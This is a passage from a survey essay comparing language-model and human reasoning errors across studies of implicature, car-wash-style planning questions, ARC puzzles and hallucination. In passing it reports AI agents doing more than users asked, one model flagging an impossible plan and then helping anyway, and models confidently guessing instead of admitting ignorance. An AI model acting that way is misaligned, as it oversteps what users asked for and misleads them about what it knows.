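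A program that answered no to every question with a false *p* would score 100% on the lawn sentences, which is better than people do, and zero on the pizza sentences. Llama 3.3 came close to doing this. It scored much higher than GPT-5 on the study's measure of understanding people, although it could have given these answers without considering what Mary wanted.

About 43% of people's answers to the pizza questions also differed from the one scored as correct. The items may have made the independent reading harder to see. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" is an offer, but the test used a remark Mary made about John, without specifying whether he was in the room.

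Morosi and colleagues contrast flexible people with rigid models, but they report the human results as averages. A rate of 57% could mean that each person chose the independent reading about half the time, or that a little over half the people always chose it and the rest never did. In the second case, many individuals were as rigid as the models. Each person saw only three pizza-type questions with a false *p*, which is too few to tell much about any individual's habits.

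Comparing the two sentence types gives better evidence for the team's conclusion. People as a group treated the lawn and the pizza differently, as their knowledge of money and ovens would suggest. GPT-5 and several other models barely distinguished the two sentence types. Even a strict logician can see that Mary has no reason to mention pizza that isn't there, and a helpful assistant should be able to point this out.

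### Which standard should decide?

Mary is fictional, so researchers can't ask her what she meant. Instead, they judge a model's interpretation against what most people say she meant. The size of that majority matters, because a model that disagrees with 88% of people has probably misunderstood her, while one that disagrees with 57% has only taken the minority view.

Even the writers of test items can be unsure what a speaker intends. Bojić and colleagues describe a man at a party who says, "Hello, my name is Stefano," and gets the reply "Mine isn't." They suggest that the other person may not care who Stefano is, or may be playing with the custom of giving one's own name in return. A test that accepted only one of these explanations would mark a reasonable answer wrong.

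One solution is to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) did this for five models. GPT-4o matched the human spread closely on all three types of implicature in the test, and smaller models matched it less well. But GPT-4o answered more literally in Morosi's study, where it was among the models that kept to classical logic. This difference suggests that the form of the question had a large effect. A drawback of matching the human spread is that the model then resembles a crowd more than an individual, since a single person doesn't give 57% of one answer and 43% of another.

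van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, add that people often reason badly without anyone concluding that they can't think. They also recommend looking at how confident a model is in a wrong answer. This would help with the conditionals, because a model that gave the classical answer by a narrow margin might give the everyday one if the question were less formal.

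### Tests on which models match or beat people

Bojić and colleagues report the most striking result in the models' favour. They wrote 20 short dialogues, most of which broke one of Grice's maxims, and asked people and models, "How do you interpret this dialogue?" They graded each answer from 1, for a poor grasp of even the literal meaning, to 5, for a clear understanding of the main point. GPT-4 averaged 4.80, and the best person averaged 4.55. A group made up mainly of Serbian students averaged 2.80, and native English speakers from the United States averaged 2.34. The paper reports that GPT-4 came first among 155 subjects, although the 147 people and five models it lists add up to 152.

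Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* (2025) calls it "daring and presumptuous" even to ask whether GPT-4 surpasses people, but doesn't examine the evidence. A more useful objection is that the open question rewarded people for explaining a joke, not only for getting it. Someone who writes "he's being sarcastic" has understood the remark about the weather, but may score lower than a chatbot that writes a paragraph about irony. The average of 2.34 is surprisingly low for adults reading everyday dialogues in their own language, so many of them probably understood more than they wrote down. The study shows that GPT-4 could explain most of these implicatures, but not that it understood them better than every person in the sample.

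Tests with less room for this effect also found GPT-4 close to the human level. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) used dialogue from a Chinese sitcom, and GPT-4 chose the right meaning 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% for people, a difference too small to be significant. In *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, GPT-4 did slightly better than people on questions about stories, and both did worst on details that a story only implied. Dolan (2024) reports a study in which GPT-4 often matched or surpassed people in understanding indirect requests but had trouble recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends unintentionally.

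People and the weaker models both had trouble with the questions about kissing and greeting. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goldberg's group, attributes this to a shared sensitivity to what speakers usually imply.

Other results are less favourable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs grasp intended meaning very unevenly and score well below people overall, but it relies on a 2024 study. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o did worse than people on irony, but matched them when the prompt explained Grice's theory.

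*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether models can interpret the same question differently depending on the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" might be a simple question, but when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by an open window, it probably means "Please close the window." The model had to choose among five possible meanings, each of which would fit in some situation. On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, got 67%, and GPT-5 got 62%.

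The gap between human and model scores is real but exaggerated. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which almost guarantees a high human score. They then chose the difficult items partly because models had tended to disagree with people about them, which lowers the models' scores.

The wrong answers are more informative than the percentages. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model read it as an insult and chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren found that models often chose interpretations stronger than the situation supported. A general bias towards literal meaning, which Morosi and colleagues propose, can't explain such errors, because they go beyond the literal meaning.

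### Walking to the car wash

Practical requests avoid some of these problems, because the user's goal helps determine which answer is right. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk. But the car has to be at the car wash, so he should drive.

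Wunderlich ran *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, and asked each model ten times whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, said "drive" every time. GPT-5 did so seven times, and 33 models never did. Models that wrongly said "walk" usually explained that the distance is short and walking saves fuel.

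In Wunderlich's own survey, 71.5% of 10,000 people who had to choose between the two options chose "drive", which contradicts his claim that any human knows the answer instinctively. That rate was still higher than those of all but seven of the models. Many of the people who chose "walk" may have clicked in a hurry. Grice's principle suggests another reason for the mistake. A cooperative speaker doesn't normally offer two options when only one is possible, so a person or model who trusts the question may assume that walking makes sense and go straight to comparing the options.

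A model can also give the correct answer for the wrong reason. In a trial run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" and gave as its reason that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. A model may also answer "drive" because it learned that this is the safe answer, or because this widely shared question appeared in its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the purpose of the trip in *The Model Says Walk*. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the better choice, and a model that still answers "drive" hasn't taken the purpose into account.

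Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind, covering many everyday situations. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the easy option, and in the other it doesn't apply. For example, one pair replaces "couch" with "lamp", which makes the object light enough to carry. The table shows how often people and five of the ten models chose the more demanding option. A perfect score would be 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

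| | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked a requirement, but in 18% of its answers it acted on one that didn't apply. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, and the other nine did worse. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which their human raters agreed.

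The models still had the most trouble when something had to be present at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They respected this kind of requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for other kinds. When the user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models said to drive in only 46% of cases.

The team also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how seven open models' preference between walking and driving changed. A model that had grasped the requirement would prefer driving at every distance. In all seven, the preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving,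 but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere. In Wunderlich's test, which was worded slightly differently, it answered "drive" only once in ten attempts.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for help with plans that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers to prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and rejected the plan in 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did so well on Li's pairs, reached only 14.4%.

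Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of questions. Wu and colleagues kept questions that had already made a strong model fail, whereas Li and colleagues chose theirs before testing any model. Wu's team also had no human participants, so its results can't show that people would do better. The results do show that a model can notice a problem and still give bad advice. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossible step and then helped with the plan anyway.

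Some requests leave out part of the goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked several open models to list all of a user's goals in planning problems where some goals were hidden. In one set of problems, Qwen found 88% of all the goals but only 75% of the hidden ones. In another, Gemma found 47% of all the goals and 30% of the hidden ones. The models also listed goals that the user didn't have.

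None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or later models, so they can't settle thezvi's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers have also reported AI agents doing more than users asked, but these reports don't show whether the agents misunderstood the requests.

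## Do language models err differently in kind from people?

People get some of the same questions wrong, including the ones about the car wash and the missing verb. A critic who uses errors as an argument against the models therefore has to show that their errors differ in kind from people's, because a difference in frequency could disappear with the next model.

"Different in kind" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

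| What may differ | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of error | A model gives a reason that no speaker of the language would give | Full answers from many people and models to the same questions, sorted by someone who doesn't know which are which |
| Items missed | People fail on long sentences and models on short ones | People and models agree on which items are hard much less than people agree with one another |
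| Reactions to wording | An irrelevant remark misleads models but not people | People and models both answer pairs of items that differ in one respect |
| Stability and confidence | A model changes its answer on every attempt but always sounds sure | Repeated questions, with confidence ratings that testers compare with accuracy |
| Causes | A person distrusts a website because of its record, a model because of its vocabulary | Experiments that change one possible cause and leave the others alone |

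A model can differ from people in one of these ways and resemble them in the others. For example, two pupils can make the same error on the same item for different reasons. Both may write that 27 + 15 is 32, one because she forgot to carry the ten and the other because he misread 27 as 17.

### Types of error

Gemini's answer about Franck looks like a mistake no person would make, but Dentella's team had no human explanations to compare it with.

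LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared mistakes without asking for explanations. They used the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which show the player a few pairs of coloured grids. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer was the one you get by colouring the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

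For each puzzle, the team had a program that carries out the correct rule. They gave an LLM this program and a wrong answer, and asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. They ran the changed programs and kept those that did. In the example, changing "least common" to "rightmost" is enough. Each program they kept is a hypothesis about the rule that the person or model followed.

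The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle, and near misses that looked like slips of the mouse. This left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people on 723 puzzles, including 6,261 different answers. Two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, tried each of 400 puzzles ten times, with GPT-OSS-120B run at three levels of reasoning effort. They produced 4,166 different wrong answers, counting each setting separately.

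The programs reproduced 49.1% of the wrong human attempts. The table gives the human figure for the 400 puzzles that the models also tried. Its last column shows how well a computer could tell each model's errors from people's.

| | Correct answers | Wrong attempts reproduced | Score for telling its errors from people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 0.58–0.61 |
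| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 0.68–0.77 (medium and low) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 0.68–0.77 (medium and low) |

People and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the programs that reproduced human errors were 19% shorter than the hand-written ones. Programs that the same method produced from correct answers were only 5% shorter, so the method explains little of the difference. Both people and models also used rules that fit only some of the examples, in about 21% of the reproduced human errors and 20 to 40% of the models'. The most common mistake for both was using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45% of the reproduced human errors, 43% of GPT-OSS-120B's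 at low effort and 64% of Qwen's.

LeGris and colleagues compare this with satisficing, a term from psychology for accepting the first solution that seems good enough. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong rules became less simple as its reasoning effort increased, which supports that interpretation.

The order of the examples affected people more than it affected most of the models. When people gave a wrong rule that explained only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones in 41% of cases and the last ones in 17%. People may have formed a rule early and stopped checking it too soon. The same gap would also appear if the designers had put the simplest examples first, but then the models should show it too, and only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort clearly did, with 36% and 22%.

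The last column scores classifiers that the team trained to guess from a program whether a person or a model had made the error. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the classifier rates a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. For all the models together, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69. They were not reliably better than guessing for the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people did. The differences between human and machine errors were also small. Extra arithmetic appeared in about 5% of the programs for human errors and 10 to 16% of those for machine errors, while people more often skipped a step of drawing or colouring.

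These results make it unlikely that most machine errors on such puzzles differ in kind from people's. Some could, since the programs reproduced only about half of the errors. The method can shorten a program or change its lines, but it can't add lines, so it misses players who made the rule too complicated. LLMs from a single family wrote the programs and sorted the errors, and they may have favoured certain kinds of explanation. The team also excluded slips of the mouse, which only people make.

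Slips do appear in a test of invented words. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of made-up nouns such as "bocket". They used 30 nouns and 40 native speakers for each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Nobody can have memorised the plural of a word that doesn't exist, so a correct answer shows that the person or model can apply the rule.

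Five of the six models did about as well as people. The sixth, BERT, an early language model from 2018, got almost nothing right. People and models made some of the same errors. The expected plural of "sungus" was "sunguses", but both sometimes wrote "sungi", presumably because the plural of "fungus" is "fungi". Pantelidou and colleagues report that only people made typing errors, put a real word in place of the invented one ("computer" for "fomputer") or added irrelevant words such as "yes".

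However, the study's sample of the models' answers includes "tree" as the plural of "watellite" and "child" as the plural of "nandy". These probably came from BERT, which was trained to fill gaps in sentences, not to follow instructions. If so, the strangest errors in the study came from a type of model that nobody now calls AGI.

### Which items they miss

A person and a model can make the same types of error on entirely different items. The share of items that both get right or both get wrong is a misleading measure of whether their errors fall on the same items, because two accurate test-takers agree most of the time by chance. If each gets 90 out of 100 items right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 81 items (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on about one (0.1 × 0.1), so their expected agreement is 0.82.

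*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image recognition, corrects for this by using a statistic called Cohen's κ (the Greek letter kappa) as a measure of error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The table applies it to the same person and model. For example, if they have only one miss in common, each also misses nine items that the other gets right, so they disagree on 18 items and agree on the other 82.

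| Misses in common | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) uses κ as a clue to whether two systems follow the same strategy. It is only a clue, because systems with different strategies may both fail to recognise a badly blurred photograph.

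People don't all miss the same items either, so a κ below 1 doesn't by itself show that a model errs differently from people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), ten people identified silhouettes, and κ for the 45 pairs of people averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. In *LAION-C* (2025), which used other images, κ between vision models and people was between 0.15 and 0.45, which its researchers take as a sign of large differences. The tests are too different to compare directly, but two people can also have a κ of 0.15.

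A low κ can mean that a model makes different errors from people, but it can also mean only that the model makes few errors. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 items right and a model gets 98, and the person misses both of the items that the model misses. The model has made no error that the person avoided, but κ is only about 0.09 because they disagree on the other 28 items that the person missed.

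κ also ignores which wrong answer each of them gave. If a person says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a model says that it is Vienna, κ counts this as agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead takes the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong option. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, as did models from the same developer. This measure has a weakness of its own, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who have never met may both say Sydney.

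The ARC puzzles give the most direct evidence on whether LLMs and people fail the same puzzles. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by success rate for people and for each of four model configurations, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between people and each configuration was 0.30 to 0.34, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of effort, which helps to explain the higher figures. Chance variation in the success rates lowers every correlation, and comparing one half of the human participants with the other half would show by how much. But a correlation of about 0.3 is low, and it is the clearest sign in these studies that models have difficulties that people don't share.

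How testers present an item can add to the difference. Chen and colleagues included puzzles in ARCANA that require the player to recognise the outline of an animal, such as a cat. People see the shape at once, but a model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to reconstruct it. The team expected pictures to help models with such puzzles, and the results confirmed this.

Errors shared among models don't show that models err differently from people. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four companies' models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. In most cases they said a script had a feature it doesn't have, especially religious use. Fukui didn't ask people the same questions, and people might have made the same assumptions about unfamiliar scripts.

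### One-word changes

Some people might also subtract the small kiwis, so the drop in accuracy after that remark doesn't by itself show that models react to wording differently from people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 433 short problems about everyday events to 46 models and divided the same problems among 142 people. Each problem had two possible answers, and some problems differed from each other by a single word.

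In one problem, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and people and models had to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both did well. When the soup was on the table instead, both usually still chose "warmer", although the answer scored as correct was "colder". In a follow-up with other foods, 79% of people chose "colder" for coffee on the table, but fewer than 1% did so for stew.

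Some of these answers may not be failures of reasoning. A reader who expects every sentence to be relevant, as Grice's principle suggests, may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. That assumption is more natural for stew than for coffee, which people often drink at a table. The problems are therefore better for testing whether people and models respond alike than for measuring how well either reasons.

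The models and people did react alike to a considerable extent. People got 71% of the problems right, and Google's open model Gemma 4 12B got 61%. The problems fell into 11 categories, each with two formats. Across these 22 combinations, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's was 0.89. In 15 of the 22, Gemma agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. Gemma was the best match among the 46 models, so these figures overstate how closely the models as a group resembled people, although the others also tended to have trouble with the same problems as people. In the follow-up, which changed only irrelevant details, the correlation between Gemma and people was weaker, at 0.40.

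Stronger models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly because they avoided mistakes that many people made. This difference is hardly evidence that the models are less intelligent.

In Morosi's study of conditionals, by contrast, most models treated the lawn and pizza examples alike, while people as a group did not. Irrelevant or minor changes in wording can mislead both people and models, but whether they do so in the same way depends on the task.

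### Stability and confidence

People's mistakes about the soup and similar problems were fairly stable. Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group some problems twice in the same session. People who got a problem wrong the first time had 3.84 times the odds of getting it wrong again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

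It is difficult to compare fairly how consistently people and models answer a repeated question, because differences may come from the test conditions. A person may remember her first answer and repeat it, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer. A tester can also make a model answer almost identically each time by lowering its temperature, which doesn't improve its judgment.

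Critics have stronger evidence that models and people differ in confidence. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) compared how six LLMs, experts and other people judged the reliability of news outlets. The models and the people followed the same procedure, and the models often reached the experts' verdicts. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, wrote a reply with Capraro and Marcus to the *Nature* article by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. The reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reports that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when the evidence was mixed, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

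This would be an important difference, because a reader can treat a doubtful answer with caution if it comes with a warning. But the format of a question can hide a model's uncertainty. An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), asked the models to label each outlet reliable or unreliable, with no third option.

People can be overconfident too, so a test also has to measure calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person who is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts should be right about 90 times. A model that sounds certain and is nearly always right may be better calibrated than a hesitant person. The reply gives no calibration figures, so it supports the claim that people and models express doubt differently, but doesn't show which judge their own reliability better.

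### Different causes behind the same answer

Loru and colleagues focused mainly on how the models reached their verdicts. They suggest that models may rely on word associations where people apply standards and consider the context. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

According to the earlier version, the team looked for this by giving three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, text from the homepages of 2,302 news sites. Each model had to give a verdict and list keywords that explained it. The team then compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on things like editorial standards and the correction of mistakes.

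The models recognised 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did less well with reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected a third of them. All three models were more likely to reject a reliable site if it was politically right-leaning. They explained their rejections with words such as "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and the terms they picked out from unreliable sites included "deep state" and the names of politicians. GPT-4o mini also rated as unreliable 75% of the sites that a second rating service puts in its middle category for credibility. One would expect this pattern from models that respond to obvious signs in the text and have trouble when the signs are mixed.

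But the models in this version were given only a homepage, while NewsGuard's staff had investigated the sites. A person who had to judge a newspaper by its front page would probably look for lurid headlines too. The published version reduces this problem by giving people and models the same procedure. The models also produced the keywords only when the team asked for reasons, and those keywords may not be what led to the verdicts. People's explanations can be unreliable in the same way. A better test would be to rewrite a reliable site in a sensational style without changing its facts, and see whether the verdicts of people and models change.

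A Scientific American article about similar research claims more than the evidence supports. It says that readers consider a source's history and whether an event could realistically have happened, that LLMs can do neither, and that the models' reasons "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The published study claims only that models may rely on word associations.

Studdiford and Lupyan did intervene in the causes, at least in the model. An LLM contains many attention heads, components that pass information from one part of a text to another. They looked for heads that respond to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of Ali, and for heads that respond to the relation itself, such as north or south. They then switched off the heads of each kind and observed the effect on the model's answers.

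Switching off the content heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had a smaller effect than switching off heads at random. The content heads therefore help cause the model's human-like errors. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, too, rely heavily on matching patterns in everyday reasoning. They may be right, but they didn't measure anything inside a human brain, and similar errors can have different causes, as with the two pupils. They also couldn't look inside the models that did better than people.

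With the invented words, people made the most mistakes in English, where 84.8% of their answers were correct, partly because some of the English words resembled irregular ones. Apart from BERT, the models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages. The number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. Pantelidou and colleagues use that number as a stand-in for the amount of training text in each language, which they don't know. A native speaker of Catalan doesn't find plurals harder because few other people speak the language, so there is good reason to think that the models' errors and people's had partly different causes. With only four languages, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

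### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. An ARC puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so people and models start with the same information. To judge a newspaper, people can draw on years of experience with the press, while a model has only what it learned in training and any text the tester supplies. So a model that approaches puzzles much as people do may still judge newspapers differently.

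The studies also tested different generations of models. Pantelidou's team included GPT-3.5 in its tests, and the early version of Loru's study used models from 2024, while Qwen3.5-27B is much newer. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Whether stronger models err more like people also seems to depend on the study. On the ARC puzzles, the errors of the more accurate configurations were harder to tell from people's, but in the everyday problems, the most accurate models resembled people least.

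The choice of measure can explain this apparent conflict. LeGris and colleagues trained their classifiers only on wrong answers, so their results describe the errors a model still makes. Studdiford and Lupyan compared accuracy across all the problems, so a model became less similar to people each time it avoided a common human mistake. A model that improved and kept only human-like errors could therefore look more like people on the first measure and less like them on the second.

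How much a model seems to differ from people also depends on which people it is compared with. NewsGuard's staff are professionals who follow written criteria, whereas the participants in most of the other studies were recruited online and paid for a short task. A model may differ much more from the professionals than from the online participants. Comparing a model with an average can also make it look more human than comparing it with individuals, because an average smooths out personal quirks. *More Accurate, Less Human* points to this problem in its own comparison with the average of ten people.

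Critics often say that no person would make a certain mistake, which is a claim about types of error. Of the five meanings of "differ in kind", this one has little support in these studies, because most of the errors that researchers could classify also occur in people. The evidence is strongest that people and models miss different items. Their errors likely have different causes in some tasks, and it is plausible that they differ in expressed confidence, but the findings on wording conflict and those on stability are too weak to decide. Whether missing different items should count against calling a system AGI depends on the criterion, since a system can have its own weaknesses and still be as capable overall as a person.

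## What explains the mistakes of language models?

The same mistake can have different causes. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may have given a number that is common in text, or it may be able to count them but have answered too quickly. The main explanations lead to different predictions about which errors stronger models will stop making, so researchers can test them against one another.

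### The pull of likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the task LLMs are trained on, predicting the next word of internet text. They compare this approach to the study of animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. By the same reasoning, a network trained to predict text should do best when the correct answer is likely text, even when the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

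Decoding a simple cipher is a task of this kind. In rot-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving the letters back works equally well whatever the message says. The team took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It made them less likely by replacing some words with others of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and less likely still by shuffling the result. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell similarly, from 97% to 53%.

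A rule of probability explains why this might happen:

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly and gives "jungle" a fit of 0.9 and "bridge" a fit of 0.1. If "bridge" is 20 times as likely in that sentence, its product is larger (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9), and the model writes the wrong word. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, "bridge" would have a fit of zero and its likelihood wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it did this calculation.

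GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Training in reasoning had therefore made errors rarer, but accuracy still depended on how common the task and the answer were.

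Results from two 2025 papers fit this account but test it less directly. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, DeepSeek-R1 solved a decoding task but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because the decoded text didn't make sense in English. *CipherBank* found that all the models it tested, including R1, made many errors with names in two types of cipher. Names are hard to guess from context, though *CipherBank* attributes the errors to weak symbolic reasoning. None of these tests covers the systems of late 2026.

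McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before testing them and changed the likelihood of the answer while keeping the procedure the same. This is good evidence that likelihood affects accuracy. To show that next-word training is the cause, someone would have to train otherwise identical networks on different objectives.

### Facts that appear only once

When asked what "PGGB" stands for, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each invented a different answer, including an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word training would produce such hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors.

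Their argument connects producing statements with recognising valid ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are falsehoods chosen at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The tester counts a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The team proves that

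rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Next-word training reduces this difference, so δ should be small afterwards.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's own output. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that accepts it produces it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. A model that rejects valid statements gives them too little probability, and most of the rest goes to falsehoods because there are so many more of them.

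If the questions are about birthdays, each has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A model that gets 10% of the test wrong must give false answers at least 2 × 10% − 2/364 − δ of the time, or about 19.5% − δ.

Some errors on the test are unavoidable. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once indicates how many others the training text left out, though the facts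 that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the simple version of the rule gives a hallucination rate of at least 20%. The full version subtracts a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so the minimum rate is only about 8%. With 100 million, the minimum is about 18%.

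The proof applies to networks before developers train them further. Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable after that, because a program could look up answers in a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called his work with Kalai "entirely theoretical", though the published paper cites a follow-up study that largely supports the link between hallucination and facts seen once in training.

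The rule about single appearances doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Other texts usually mention a published work many times, so the rule predicts few such errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be true, but it is a separate explanation from the rule.

The explanation also depends on how "hallucination" is defined. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a fact as anything in the source texts. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacked. The newer argument avoids this problem because it can count only falsehoods as errors.

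### Why models keep guessing

After next-word training, developers could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

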